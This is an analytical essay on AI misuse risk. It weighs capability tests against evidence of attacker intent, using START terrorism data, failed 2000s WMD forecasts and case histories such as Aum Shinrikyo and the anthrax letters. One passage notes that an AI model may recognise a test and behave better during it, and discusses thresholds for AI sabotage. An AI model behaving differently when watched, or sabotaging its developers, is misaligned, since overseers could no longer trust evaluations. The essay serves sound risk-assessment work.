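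In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the motive by choosing the harmful task and either assigning it to volunteers or doing it themselves. Randomised trials deliberately keep motivation from affecting the comparison. Researchers divide people by chance so that the two groups will be about equally keen and able, and any large difference between them is probably due to the AI. Even a perfect trial with a million participants would therefore not measure how many people outside the laboratory want to attack.

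Motivation may still affect how well the results apply elsewhere. A volunteer with two days may give up where a fanatic with a year would try again, so the trial may understate what an attacker could do. But a volunteer also works in safety, with no need to hide materials from neighbours or the police. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the most informative experiments would need bad actors to cooperate. Their example is a Russian-backed propaganda organisation, and nobody could ethically give it a new model to see what it did.

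### Keeping the steps apart

In Goldstein and Sastry's framework, whether a system can do a harmful thing, and how well, is mainly a question about the machine. To find out whether people use it that way, Goldstein and Sastry ask exactly what people did with the system, who they were and how often they did it. Analysts may expect terrorists to ask a chatbot about chemistry, but the terrorists might instead use it to choose a time and place for an attack or to organise their communications. One person asking once about a chemical weapon would also be very different from dozens of groups asking repeatedly, with follow-up questions that suggest they are acting on the answers.

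Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by an AI model. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only slightly less often than the others. The experiment showed that someone could use AI to fake public opinion fairly convincingly, but investigators have to look for real cases to learn whether lobbyists or foreign governments do so, and how often.

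Analysts who don't study what adversaries are likely to do tend to rely on their own ideas instead. Goldstein and Sastry call one version of this error mirroring, in which analysts assume that adversaries will misuse a system as they themselves would. A biologist looking for dangers in a chatbot will probably think of biological ones. The biologist may be right about what the chatbot can do but wrong about what appeals to violent people.

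The CSIS article, by Carter Musheno, an intern at the think tank, measures an actor's "distance to harm". Musheno describes a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder of money, skill, materials and contacts that the actor climbs to reach it. A state or a trained scientist starts with many of the rungs in place, and AI can add others. The same model may therefore bring a novice only a little closer to a biological weapon while enabling a well-equipped laboratory to make one. An ordinary person seeking a nuclear weapon would still lack enriched uranium, however good the AI's advice.

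The CSIS approach describes capability better than a test score does, because it considers who has the model and what they still lack. It lists six things for evaluators to measure, including the actor's existing resources, the bottleneck that AI removes and the physical constraints that remain. The list does not include whether the actor wants to cause harm. Many professional virologists can presumably already get past some of these barriers, or nearly can, but that is a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

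*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because harm also depends on what attackers do and how vulnerable their targets are. Capability tests therefore do not measure risk directly, and estimates that leave out attackers' behaviour and incentives can be too low as well as too high. For example, a company might overlook a mediocre model that thousands of criminals find convenient while worrying about a highly capable one that they ignore.

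The chain of links set out earlier makes it possible to say which kind of evidence bears on which step.

| Link in the chain | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Number able | Capability tests and uplift studies |
| Share who want to | Case histories, interviews and investigations |
| Share of those who try in a year | Monitoring of AI use and records of attacks |
| Share of attempts that succeed | Laboratory trials in part, and past attempts |
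| Harm per success | Past attacks and models of their effects |

Frontier safety frameworks draw mostly on evidence for the top row. There is some evidence for the middle rows, but it is patchy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven areas in which the company disrupted harmful activity. Jackson and colleagues warn that as attackers start to use AI routinely, and in ways outsiders cannot see, researchers will have fewer recent attacks without AI to use for comparison. They still want developers to combine such records with test results and expert judgment in numerical models of risk.

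### Is it reasonable to leave attackers out?

The developers reply that a threshold is a precaution, so they can act on it without believing that an attack is likely. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because improving test results had made it harder to rule out the need for them, and it called this "a precautionary decision". OpenAI followed the same reasoning when it said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

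Timing strengthens the case for basing threat models on capability. A company can test what a model is able to do before releasing it, but nobody can observe how the public misuses it until after release. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot take them back when attacks begin. Safeguards added only after evidence of intent appeared would then be too late to help.

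The reply is weaker when safeguards have serious drawbacks. A classifier that stops a few dangerous answers may also hinder honest biologists, and stricter security can slow research. Google takes such drawbacks into account and recommends against the most expensive security for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because defenders can use AI too. To decide whether such a safeguard is worthwhile, a company needs at least a rough idea of how many attacks the safeguard would prevent, which depends on how many people would attempt one.

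The best-known argument from the number of capable people is in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt. He warned that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people could have access to the information needed to start a new pandemic on their own. As in Bostrom's argument, even a very rare motive would then matter. Suppose that 20,000 people have the ability and act independently. If each has a one in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic in a given year, the chance of at least one pandemic that year is about 18%. If each person's chance is one in a million, it is about 2%.

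Either figure would be alarming for an event that could kill millions, so Esvelt doesn't need a precise estimate of intent to justify better preparation. But he does need intent to be above some minimum, and the number of trained people can't show that it is. His remedies depend less on the estimate than his forecast does, because early detection of new diseases and better protection against infection would also help in a natural pandemic. They could be worth funding even if nobody ever attacked.

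In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad finds too little evidence that engineered diseases pose a substantial threat to humanity's survival. He doubts both that such an attack would be feasible and that groups with the necessary skill want to kill everyone. The doubt about motive is a serious objection to forecasts of extinction, since almost any political cause needs some of its supporters to survive. It is a weaker objection to Esvelt's warning about pandemics in general, because someone could start an epidemic out of hatred for one city or government without wanting or expecting it to destroy humanity.

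In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether the model is the right place to stop misuse. They argue that a request often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is harmful, because the harm depends on what the user does next. A persuasive email, for example, could be used for advertising or fraud. They would put more effort into defences that act after the model has produced its output, such as email filters, which work whether or not the criminal used AI.

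Their argument works well for fraud, where banks and email providers see many attempts and can improve their defences after each one. It is harder to apply to a pandemic, because a single successful attack could be disastrous and there may be no earlier failures to learn from. Anthropic says it prioritises biological attacks partly because they are hard to defend against. Limiting what a model will do is easier to justify for biological attacks than for email fraud, even if the number of attackers is equally uncertain.

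The case for relying on capability is different when the possible attacker is the AI model itself. Analysts can study a terrorist group's writings and past attacks, but they have no settled way to determine a model's aims, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Anthropic defines its threshold for misaligned AI by what a system could do "if directed toward this goal", whether or not the system has that goal. It then asks developers to argue that their systems will not carry out sabotage, at first mainly because they lack the ability, and later with evidence about their propensities as well. Google can accept a model that has reached its lower threshold for this danger if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it harmful.

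The argument that a model is safe because it is not capable enough also stops working as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from AI that automates research as very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace its researchers, though it said this was getting harder to demonstrate. By August, according to ai.rud.is, the company's best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative, and it was less sure of its conclusion.

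## Terrorism incident databases and expert forecasts of mass-casualty attacks

Records of past plots give some indication of how many people try to carry out chemical or biological attacks, which tests of AI models do not. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a public database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots and attacks by non-state groups and individuals. The attacks it lists have been far smaller than many experts feared twenty years ago.

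### How START counts plots and attacks

Binder (2025) explains in *Foundational Datasets* how START built the database. His team used only public sources, such as newspaper reports, and did not interview investigators or consult restricted government files. The team listed attacks and attempted attacks from 1990 to 2024, along with plots that the authorities stopped or the plotters abandoned. These unfinished plots are evidence about people who wanted such a weapon but never used one.

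| START's count, 1990 to 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Events of all kinds | 593 |
| Attacks and attempted attacks | 284 |
| Attacks and attempts with a biological agent | 28 |
| Attacks in which the agent is known to have killed someone | 65 |
| Known deaths from the agents | 546 |
| Known injuries from the agents | at least 5,845 |

Of the 284 attacks, 65 (23%) were fatal, although Binder's report gives the share as 31.3%. Public sources do not show how many people the agent killed in another 28 attacks, so the true death toll is probably higher. The known deaths average about 16 a year worldwide.

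More than four-fifths of the attacks involved chemicals. About half of the biological events, including plots, involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things and can't spread from person to person. START has found no attack or attempt since 2011 that used a biological agent other than a toxin. More than a decade of the data therefore includes no attacker who started an epidemic, though many AI threat models centre on such an attacker.

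The number of events rose quickly in the early 1990s and has generally fallen since about 2000. 2017 was the last year with more than ten. A few organisations caused most of the peaks: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place in or around an active insurgency. A decision by one group's leaders can produce a dozen attacks, and the next few years may be quiet, so an average annual rate can be misleading.

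The counts also depend on what governments and journalists disclose. Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two others in the whole period. The United States accounts for 125 events and for 187 of the 541 people in START's companion database of perpetrators. Binder attributes the second figure mainly to the openness of American courts. Some cases come to light years later, so START may still add events to the most recent years, but late reporting is unlikely to explain a decline that began around 2000.

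None of these figures measures how often people who have a capability use it. START counts plots, so its data leave out a chemist who could poison a reservoir but has never considered it.

### Giving up the weapon but not the attack

START has identified 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned. In at least 12 of them, the plotters still wanted to kill people and went on to plan a conventional attack, as a British couple did in 2016 when they switched from a toxin to a bomb.

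The step in the chain called "share who want to" therefore combines the wish to commit mass murder with the wish to do it with a biological weapon. Suppose that 1,000 people want to commit mass murder, that 1 in 50 of them would choose a biological weapon over a gun or a bomb, and that 1 in 4 of those would stick with the choice when it proved difficult. Five people would remain, so an analyst who counted all 1,000 would overestimate the number of determined biological attackers by a factor of 200. These numbers are invented, but the 12 plots show that the distinction is real.

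The count of 12 out of 32 is a minimum because it includes only confirmed cases. Binder thinks some people who carried out conventional attacks may have first considered a chemical or biological weapon without anyone finding out, though he has no proof. Plotters can change their minds more than once. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plot, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then returned to the chemical plot before the police intervened.

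The database seldom shows why plotters gave up on a weapon, and the reason affects what to expect in future. If a weapon became easier to make, plotters who had abandoned it as too difficult might try again, while those who had found a bomb more satisfying probably would not. Binder calls for more research on how terrorists choose weapons. He adds that a government might sometimes do better not to push plotters away from chemical weapons, since their next plan could be more likely to succeed.

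### Which groups seek these weapons

Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, analysed an earlier version of the START data, with 517 cases from 1990 to 2016. Religious extremists were responsible for 31% of the cases, ethnic nationalists for 22%, and lone individuals or small cells with idiosyncratic motives for 11%. From 2012 onwards, religious extremists were responsible for 71%, but there were only 38 cases in that period.

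These percentages do not show which kind of group is most likely to seek such a weapon, because they leave out how many groups of each kind never did. In the 2012 article *Connections Can Be Toxic*, Victor Asal, Ackerman and Karl Rethemeyer looked for organisational factors behind the pursuit of CBRN weapons. In a model Ackerman developed later, a group has to learn of a technology, decide to pursue it, and succeed in acquiring it. Ackerman and Jacome say that most terrorists choose weapons conservatively, copying those that others have used, and that only a minority have ever tried unconventional ones. They conclude that analysts should worry about particular pairings of group and technology. Like Bostrom, they warn that a first successful attack could encourage imitators.

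Of the 199 events that START attributes to Islamists, 70 were attacks or attempts, compared with 2 of 22 for the far right and all 22 for anti-abortion extremists. Binder's table labels this share "success", but it may mostly reflect how closely the police were watching each movement, because if nobody is watching, plots become public only when someone attacks.

Little is known about the perpetrators' skills. START's perpetrator database lacks education data for 393 of its 541 people. Of the other 148, 105 had at least some university education, though journalists may be more likely to mention a degree than the lack of one. Binder judges that the perpetrators generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills.

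The deadliest individuals in that database had criminal rather than terrorist motives. Twelve people each carried out a plot that killed five or more, and together these plots killed 203. Only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education. START keeps purely criminal cases in a separate trial database of 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, which caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. An analyst who used only the terrorism figures would therefore miss many people who were willing to poison others. In the criminal cases too, every biological event involved a toxin.

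### What a low count can hide

Ackerman and Jacome found no attack by a non-state group that unequivocally involved a "weapon of mass destruction", by which they mean a weapon with catastrophic effects beyond those of nearly all conventional attacks. Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack in Tokyo, which killed 12 people by their count, was among the closest to qualifying.

A record with no biological attacks that caused mass deaths is consistent with a fairly high risk. If such attacks happened at a steady average rate of one every 11.5 years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in the 34.5 years that START covers. The record is good evidence against a rate of one every two or three years, but it is too short to distinguish one every thirty years from one every thousand.

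A low count also does not show whether would-be attackers were unable or unwilling, which are hard to separate even in principle because difficulty affects what people want. In 1999 American intelligence agencies told GAO, Congress's audit office, that terrorists were less likely to use chemical and biological agents than explosives, partly because the agents were hard to turn into weapons and the results were unpredictable. That preference could change if the agents became easier to turn into weapons.

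Secrecy adds to the uncertainty because intelligence agencies may have stopped serious plots without disclosing them, and some plotters may have given up before anyone noticed them. Secrecy is less of a problem for large attacks, since thousands of deaths would be hard to hide, although people might mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one.

### The forecasts of 2004 to 2008

In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States was more likely than not within a decade. No such attack has occurred.

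The following year Richard Lugar, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), which reported answers from 85 of the 132 experts on weapons and national security he had approached. In his introduction, Lugar treats capability as intent by telling readers to expect that terrorists "will use weapons of mass destruction if allowed the opportunity", whereas the experts gave probabilities.

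| Attack somewhere in the world | Within 5 years: average (median) | Within 10 years: average (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion, by a state or terrorists | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) |
| Biological attack by terrorists with numerous deaths | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) |
| Chemical attack by terrorists with numerous deaths | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) |
| Radiological attack by terrorists affecting much of a city | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) |

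Lugar put the combined chance of at least one such attack as high as 50% within five years and 70% within ten. Those periods ended in 2010 and 2015. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, checked the forecasts and found that none of the attacks had happened by the time they wrote. The chemical forecast is the least clear-cut, because the survey did not define "numerous" and insurgents in Iraq used truck bombs carrying chlorine in those years.

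Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts predicted poorly, which seems a little harsh. Someone who gives an attack a 30% chance thinks it probably won't happen, and even Lugar's combined figure of 70% left a 30% chance of a decade without an attack. In late 2009 a writer at the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) joked that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid, but a 20% forecast isn't wrong just because no attack occurs. Purely as an illustration, Booker and colleagues combined the nuclear forecasts with the attack-free years that followed, and the average five-year estimate fell only from 16.4% to 12.8%.

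If the combined chance of an attack had stayed at 50% in every five-year period, the chance of no attack in the fifteen years to 2020 would have been one in eight. This goes beyond what the experts were asked, but it suggests that their figures were too high. The four who said that a nuclear attack within ten years was certain were wrong.

The answers also show signs of guessing. Booker and colleagues found unusually many answers between 50% and 59%, compared with the ranges on either side, and suspect that many experts wrote exactly 50%. People often say 50% when they don't know, and in a survey about rare events this pushes up the average. Lugar warned that he had not conducted a scientific poll, but few readers took much notice. Of the 119 documents Booker and colleagues found that cited the survey, only 14 criticised it outright, and another 15 raised doubts but used its figures anyway.

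In an appendix to the same study, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quote a *Wall Street Journal* column in which Carl Bialik argued that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk, because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. He may be right, but experts could also overstate risk sincerely, because people who spend their careers imagining attacks find them easy to imagine.

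In December 2008 a commission created by Congress published *World at Risk*. It stated that, unless the world acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained that the commission never explained how it had arrived at "more likely than not". The WMD Commission's 2010 follow-up report, *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism*, gives four grounds: terrorists were trying to acquire such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, they had the reach and organisation to use them, and the materials and technology were spreading. These are reasons for concern about both intent and capability, but they do not support a probability above 50% or any other specific estimate.

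Whether the forecast failed depends on what counts as a weapon of mass destruction. If the term means a weapon that kills on a massive scale, nobody used one in a terrorist attack before the deadline. But Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, said the estimate behind the forecast could cover a single letter that killed one person or a few, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. Most readers would have pictured something much worse. A forecast that covers such different attacks is hard to score and not much use for planning.

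The three forecasts were not independent of each other either. Allison took part in Lugar's survey, and the WMD Commission's *The Clock Is Ticking* lists him as a commissioner, so the forecasts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Analysts in the wider field agreed less. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras sampled analysts' estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism and found that they differed widely.

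Some official assessments have proved more accurate. The *First Annual Report to The President and The Congress* (1999), by an advisory panel on how well the United States could respond to terrorists with such weapons, disputed the common belief that a devastating attack was a matter of "when" rather than "if". The panel considered smaller attacks more likely in the near term and expected terrorists to keep preferring conventional explosives. It gave no probabilities, but START's data fit its description well.

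### Planning that began with the worst case

GAO found in 1999 that the American health department was stockpiling drugs and vaccines without a sound assessment of the threat. Several of the planned items did not match the agents that intelligence agencies thought terrorists were likely to use. The list seemed to be based on the worst consequences that an informal group of health and medical officials could imagine, and the group had not documented its method. The department's spending on bioterrorism had risen from $7 million in 1996 to about $160 million in 1999.

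The department replied that GAO had underestimated the threat and relied on evidence from battlefields rather than cities. GAO answered that it had also consulted specialists in infectious disease and civilian disasters. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, soon showed that biological attacks on civilians were a real possibility, which GAO had not denied. GAO wanted experts to rank attacks by both likelihood and severity because the government could not afford to prepare for everything and had to choose which drugs to buy.

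Alarms can also inflate the apparent threat. The FBI opened 74 criminal investigations related to weapons of mass destruction in 1997 and 181 in 1998, of which 112 concerned biological materials. Most involved threats or hoaxes, so the increase shows that more people intended to frighten others with disease rather than to spread it.

Milton Leitenberg, a longtime researcher on biological weapons, found a similar gap in the computer models that American agencies commissioned after 2001. In *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, Leitenberg (2018) says that the modellers ran millions of simulated releases with varying wind, temperature and humidity. All of the simulations assumed a high-quality weapon, and nobody discussed who could make or obtain one, or spread it over an American city. The modellers studied the harm per success in great detail but took the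 earlier links in the chain for granted.

Such models can help a hospital estimate how many beds it would need, but they are not threat assessments, because even a million simulations of the weather add no information about the attacker. Leitenberg regards the anthrax letters as the one outstanding exception to the record of failure, and the sender was a highly trained researcher at a leading American biodefence laboratory. That case supports worrying about insiders who already have the skills and materials, but it is much weaker evidence about amateurs.

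### Did the warnings prevent the attacks?

Forecasters can reply that governments acted on their warnings and prevented the attacks. Allison and the commission both made their forecasts conditional on the world failing to change course, so a decade without such an attack could mean that prevention worked.

Some evidence supports this. START lists 309 plots that never became attacks, and the plotters are known to have abandoned only 32 of them, so the authorities probably stopped a large share of the rest. Binder notes that rises and falls in the number of unfinished plots seem to follow stronger enforcement. However, most of the plotters had little technical skill, so the police may have prevented many small attacks without preventing a catastrophic one.

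The timing also counts against the reply, because the decline in START's figures began around 2000, several years before Allison, Lugar and the commission published their forecasts. Earlier warnings may have helped, since counter-terrorism budgets were already growing in the 1990s, but some of that money paid for treating victims, which does not stop an attacker. The experts also knew about existing precautions when they gave their estimates, so only improvements they did not expect could explain why their forecasts were too high. Lugar's report, for example, notes that a joint programme with Russia had already destroyed 6,624 nuclear warheads.

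For nuclear weapons, such improvements are plausible. In its 2010 report, the commission praised President Obama's efforts to strengthen controls on nuclear weapons and materials. It considered biological weapons the more likely danger, and there it credited the government with some progress on prevention but gave it an F for its ability to respond to an attack. It said that the overall risk had kept growing since 2008, and that planners should assume that a likely attack "WILL occur" unless the trend changed. Either prevention had not yet reduced the danger, with less than four years left to do so, or the commissioners had misjudged the danger even with fresh evidence.

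## Case histories of violent groups that held back and groups that did not

START's database seldom indicates why a group did not use a particular weapon, but for a few groups, informants, trials and captured papers give some indication. The witnesses often disagree, and in the best-known case of restraint it is unclear whether the group was ever able to attack.

### The subway plot that al-Qaeda's deputy leader cancelled

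In early 2003 the CIA heard of an al-Qaeda plan to release cyanide gas on the New York subway. According to *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, an extract from Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine*, an informant said the attackers had reached New York the previous autumn and studied their targets. They were 45 days from acting when Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, called them off for reasons the informant did not know.

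President Bush and his advisers could not agree on a reason either. Suskind describes Cheney asking whether American pressure had forced the cancellation, or whether al-Zawahiri thought the attack too small to follow those of September 2001. The second explanation has had more support. Newsday reported that American eavesdroppers had intercepted a message in which al-Zawahiri dropped the plot for "something better". *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, a 2010 paper by Mowatt-Larssen, the former CIA officer who led the agency's work on the subject, argues that al-Qaeda's leaders wanted nuclear or large-scale biological weapons and had little interest in crude poisons. He thinks they learned of the subway plan only when it was well advanced.

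A British informant in al-Qaeda, who uses the name Aimen Dean, gives another reason for calling off the attack. He says al-Zawahiri feared that Washington would use it as proof that Saddam Hussein had armed al-Qaeda, and so justify invading Iraq. The United States invaded that March anyway, so the reason no longer applied within weeks, but nobody revived the plan. That may be because police had caught several conspirators in February on their way to Bahrain with the plans on a laptop.

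Orton (2019), in *The Memoir of a British Spy in Al-Qaeda*, finds much of Dean's story believable but wonders how anyone could remember so many conversations in such detail after so long. Dean's co-authors, an academic editor and a CNN journalist, say they corroborated key details. They could check an arrest much more easily than al-Zawahiri's private reasoning. In PBS's *How an al Qaida jihadi became an MI6 spy*, Dean lists the plot among the attacks he helped prevent. But Arab News (2006), summarising Suskind, dates the cancellation to January, before the arrests.

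Some officials doubted that there had been much to cancel. *Questions Surround Alleged al Qaeda Cyanide Plot* (ABC News, 2006) cites law enforcement sources who said that al-Qaeda's leaders had discussed the plan, but that there was no evidence of a cell in the United States ready to carry it out. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, thought the report of the plot was suspiciously specific, and added that if a team had been ready, "they would have done it". Clarke's reasoning reverses the inference from capability to intent. He assumes that a team able to attack would attack, and concludes from the lack of an attack that no such team existed, which rules out the possibility that a capable team held back.

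The weapon may not have been very good either. The Independent repeated an official's remark that the attackers would be lucky to kill everyone in one car, which a man with a pistol could also do. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) relayed the doubts of the chemist George Smith, who asked why, if the device was so easy to make, nobody had used it since. However, The Jerusalem Post's *Al-Qaida called off NYC gas attack* quoted a New York police spokesman as saying that the force had known of the plot and taken precautions. The FBI would not confirm the details.

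It seems fairly safe to conclude that al-Qaeda had a weapon design and that al-Zawahiri decided against using it. It is much less certain whether he was restraining a team in New York or rejecting a proposal. Either way, he still wanted to kill Americans in large numbers, so the case is evidence only about his decision on one weapon at one time.

### Why al-Qaeda has not used such weapons elsewhere

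Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, rejects restraint as an explanation. She credits American and allied agencies, which raided laboratories, arrested plotters and killed specialists, and she warns that this pressure has since weakened. She also shows that senior al-Qaeda figures still call for weapons of mass destruction in texts published since 2022. Some of those texts, however, are clearer about having the weapons than about using them. Saif al-Adel, al-Qaeda's de facto leader, wrote in 2023 that the weapons were essential as a deterrent and that their use would depend on what the enemy did. Bin Laden also described his supposed arsenal as a deterrent in 2001.

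Her argument also requires al-Qaeda to have been close to success, and experts disagree about whether it was. Harmouch writes that the group obtained strains of anthrax and that only the American invasion of Afghanistan stopped the work. Leitenberg, relying on declassified documents, says the group never had a strain capable of causing disease and gave the job to an unqualified former medical technician. Peter Bergen, in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, puts the budget of the chemical and biological programme at $2,000 to $4,000. If Leitenberg and Bergen are right, the programme was unlikely to produce a weapon even without the invasion.

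Terrorism Monitor's *Three Explanations for al-Qaeda's Lack of a CBRN Attack* considers disruption, deterrence and patience. It doubts that disruption was enough, because al-Qaeda carried out devastating conventional attacks in ten countries over the same period. That is a fair point, but a bombing takes less time and skill than a biological weapon, so police pressure could prevent a biological attack without preventing bombings. On deterrence, it suggests that al-Qaeda's leaders feared an American invasion of Pakistan's tribal areas, where they were hiding.

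Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq did not hold back. In 2007, according to Bergen, it added chlorine to more than a dozen bombs. The gas made hundreds of people ill, but the blasts caused most of the deaths. The attacks stopped within months, partly because the bombers never learned to make the gas deadly and partly because American forces hunted them down and restricted the supply of chlorine. In a count of attacks from later years, the group would appear as one that knew a method and no longer used it, for reasons unrelated to moral restraint.

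### The Tamil Tigers and the container in Moscow

The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka until 2009, also tried chlorine. The Wikipedia article *Allegations of chemical weapons use in the Sri Lankan Civil War* describes their 1990 attack on an army camp at Kiran, with barrels of commercial gas, as the first time a non-state group used a chemical weapon in warfare. *Chemical Weapons in Sri Lanka*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, treats the Tigers' possession of chemical weapons as confirmed by the Sri Lankan government but finds their use very difficult to verify. The government later accused the Tigers of small gas attacks in the last phase of the war, when it had an obvious interest in discrediting them.

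If the usual account is right, the Tigers could have used their chemical weapon again but did not do so regularly in the remaining nineteen years of the war. In a 2009 study, the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman describes the Kiran attack as an improvisation by fighters who were short of conventional arms. The gas reportedly drifted back towards their own side. The Tigers also depended on money from Tamils abroad, and a reputation for gassing people might have put those donors off. They sent suicide bombers against politicians and civilians for years, so they were not squeamish in general. They seem to have judged this weapon unreliable and politically damaging, so the case belongs mainly under lack of desire.

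In November 1995 the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find a container of radioactive caesium that his men had left in a Moscow park. The crew found it, and nobody had tried to disperse the contents. In June of that year, Basayev had led a raid on a hospital in Budyonnovsk in which more than a hundred people died, and in 2004 he claimed responsibility for the Beslan school siege, in which more than 330 died. Moral limits are therefore a poor explanation for why he did not have the caesium dispersed.

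Fear of retaliation is not a much better explanation, because Russian forces had already destroyed much of Grozny, the Chechen capital. Most likely, the container was more useful as a threat. It frightened Moscow and showed that Chechens could reach the city, whereas dispersing the material might have killed few people and lost the separatists sympathy abroad. Basayev's men may also have had no good way to disperse it. An analyst has to decide whether this counts as non-use at all. Nobody released the material, but Basayev used it to frighten people, and that may have been all he wanted.

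### Medical sources in occupied Mosul

While Islamic State held the Iraqi city of Mosul from 2014 to 2017, two powerful radioactive sources from hospital equipment were in storage on the university campus. Leitenberg says that the group did not know where the sources were and did not try to recover them.

It is hard to believe that Islamic State was unwilling in this case, because it was using other unconventional weapons at the time. Private researchers counted 76 alleged chemical attacks by the group up to October 2017, 48 in Iraq and 28 in Syria. Leitenberg warns that this total may be substantially inflated, since both the Syrian government and Islamic State had reasons to exaggerate. Investigators verified only a handful of the alleged mustard gas attacks, and there were no reported deaths. Still, the group had made poor-quality mustard gas and fired it at its enemies.

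Mosul is the clearest example of a capability that went unused because nobody in the group recognised it, though it is very hard to prove that no one in a large organisation knew something. A fighter could have seen the equipment and been afraid to touch it. If Leitenberg is right, the group's ignorance protected the city, and one hospital employee could have ended that protection by telling the fighters what the equipment was.

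### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo had more money and more scientists than any of these groups. Bergen reports that it recruited 300 scientists, had hundreds of millions of dollars, and sent delegations to Russia, where one leader noted in his diary that the sect would pay up to $15 million for a nuclear device. It never obtained one. It also tried to make biological weapons and released material in Tokyo in 1993, but doctors there found no cases of disease.

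Leitenberg, relying partly on information from Tokyo's chief toxicologist, explains that Aum failed mainly because it had only harmless vaccine strains of anthrax. The man in charge, Seiichi Endo, had a master's degree and was not a microbiologist. He told colleagues he had mastered a technique in two weeks that a postdoctoral researcher in a Japanese laboratory had failed to master in six months. Apparently nobody in the sect could contradict him. The lack of victims in 1993 was therefore due to incompetence rather than restraint.

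Aum turned to nerve gas, which it could make, and carried out its 1995 subway attack as the police were closing in. John Parachini, a weapons researcher at the Monterey Institute, told Congress in 1999 that roughly 5,000 people went to hospital and that the gas had injured only several hundred of those. Newspapers often report the larger figure as the number of injured.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies review in 2011 found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from a flask that more than a hundred people, including Ivins, could access, and none of the others is a suspect.

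That gives a use rate of just under 1% over the few years the flask existed, thousands of times higher than Bostrom's guess of one in a million. It is a bad estimate because investigators picked out that flask only after somebody had used it for murder. If 10,000 other people worked with dangerous microbes in those years, the same rate would predict up to a hundred attacks by them, and nobody has found one. A fairer estimate would include everyone with comparable skills and materials, which lowers the rate a great deal but not to zero. It is also unclear how many people the sender wanted to kill. Bergen notes that he may have been targeting only particular individuals.

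### Reasons for restraint

Most explanations for restraint start with the people whose approval a group needs. Gurr and Cole (2000) argue in *Strategic and Political Disincentives to Using NBC Weapons* (nuclear, biological and chemical) that secular and nationalist groups want popular support and would lose it by killing indiscriminately. They find this disincentive strongest for non-racist secular groups, and only for attacks meant to kill large numbers of people at random. Otherwise, they say, other considerations may override it.

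Bale and Ackerman, in *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, add fear of retaliation as a reason for holding back. A nationalist group usually lives among its own people on territory the enemy can reach, so its neighbours would suffer for whatever it did. They also suggest that most secular groups considered mass killing with such weapons "beyond the pale", either on principle or because the political damage would outweigh any gain. Outsiders can't easily tell these two motives apart, because a group that fears losing supporters will probably say it is acting on principle.

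Guns and bombs are also more reliable than unconventional weapons. Bale and Ackerman point out that someone content to kill dozens or hundreds of people can do so more easily and at less risk with explosives. Gurr and Cole add that terrorists are unfamiliar with unconventional weapons. Mowatt-Larssen thinks this reasoning does not fit al-Qaeda's leaders, who chose weapons to suit their targets and in 2001 passed over much simpler plots to hijack several airliners at once.

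Other restraints come from inside the group. Joel Busher, Donald Holbrook and Graham Macklin call them "internal brakes" in a 2019 study of British jihadists, the British far right in the 1990s and radical animal rights activists. They describe five kinds. Members may think that less violence works better, or find some acts immoral. They may see themselves as people who don't do such things, or come to hate their opponents less. The organisation may also develop habits and interests that favour restraint, such as requiring leaders to approve attacks or wanting to protect a publication. Al-Zawahiri's veto fits the last kind, whatever his reason for it. R.I.S.E., an American group of the 1970s, fits it in part. The group planned to wipe out humanity with disease and then repopulate the world, but it scaled the plan down to poisoning Chicago's water, and some members went to the FBI.

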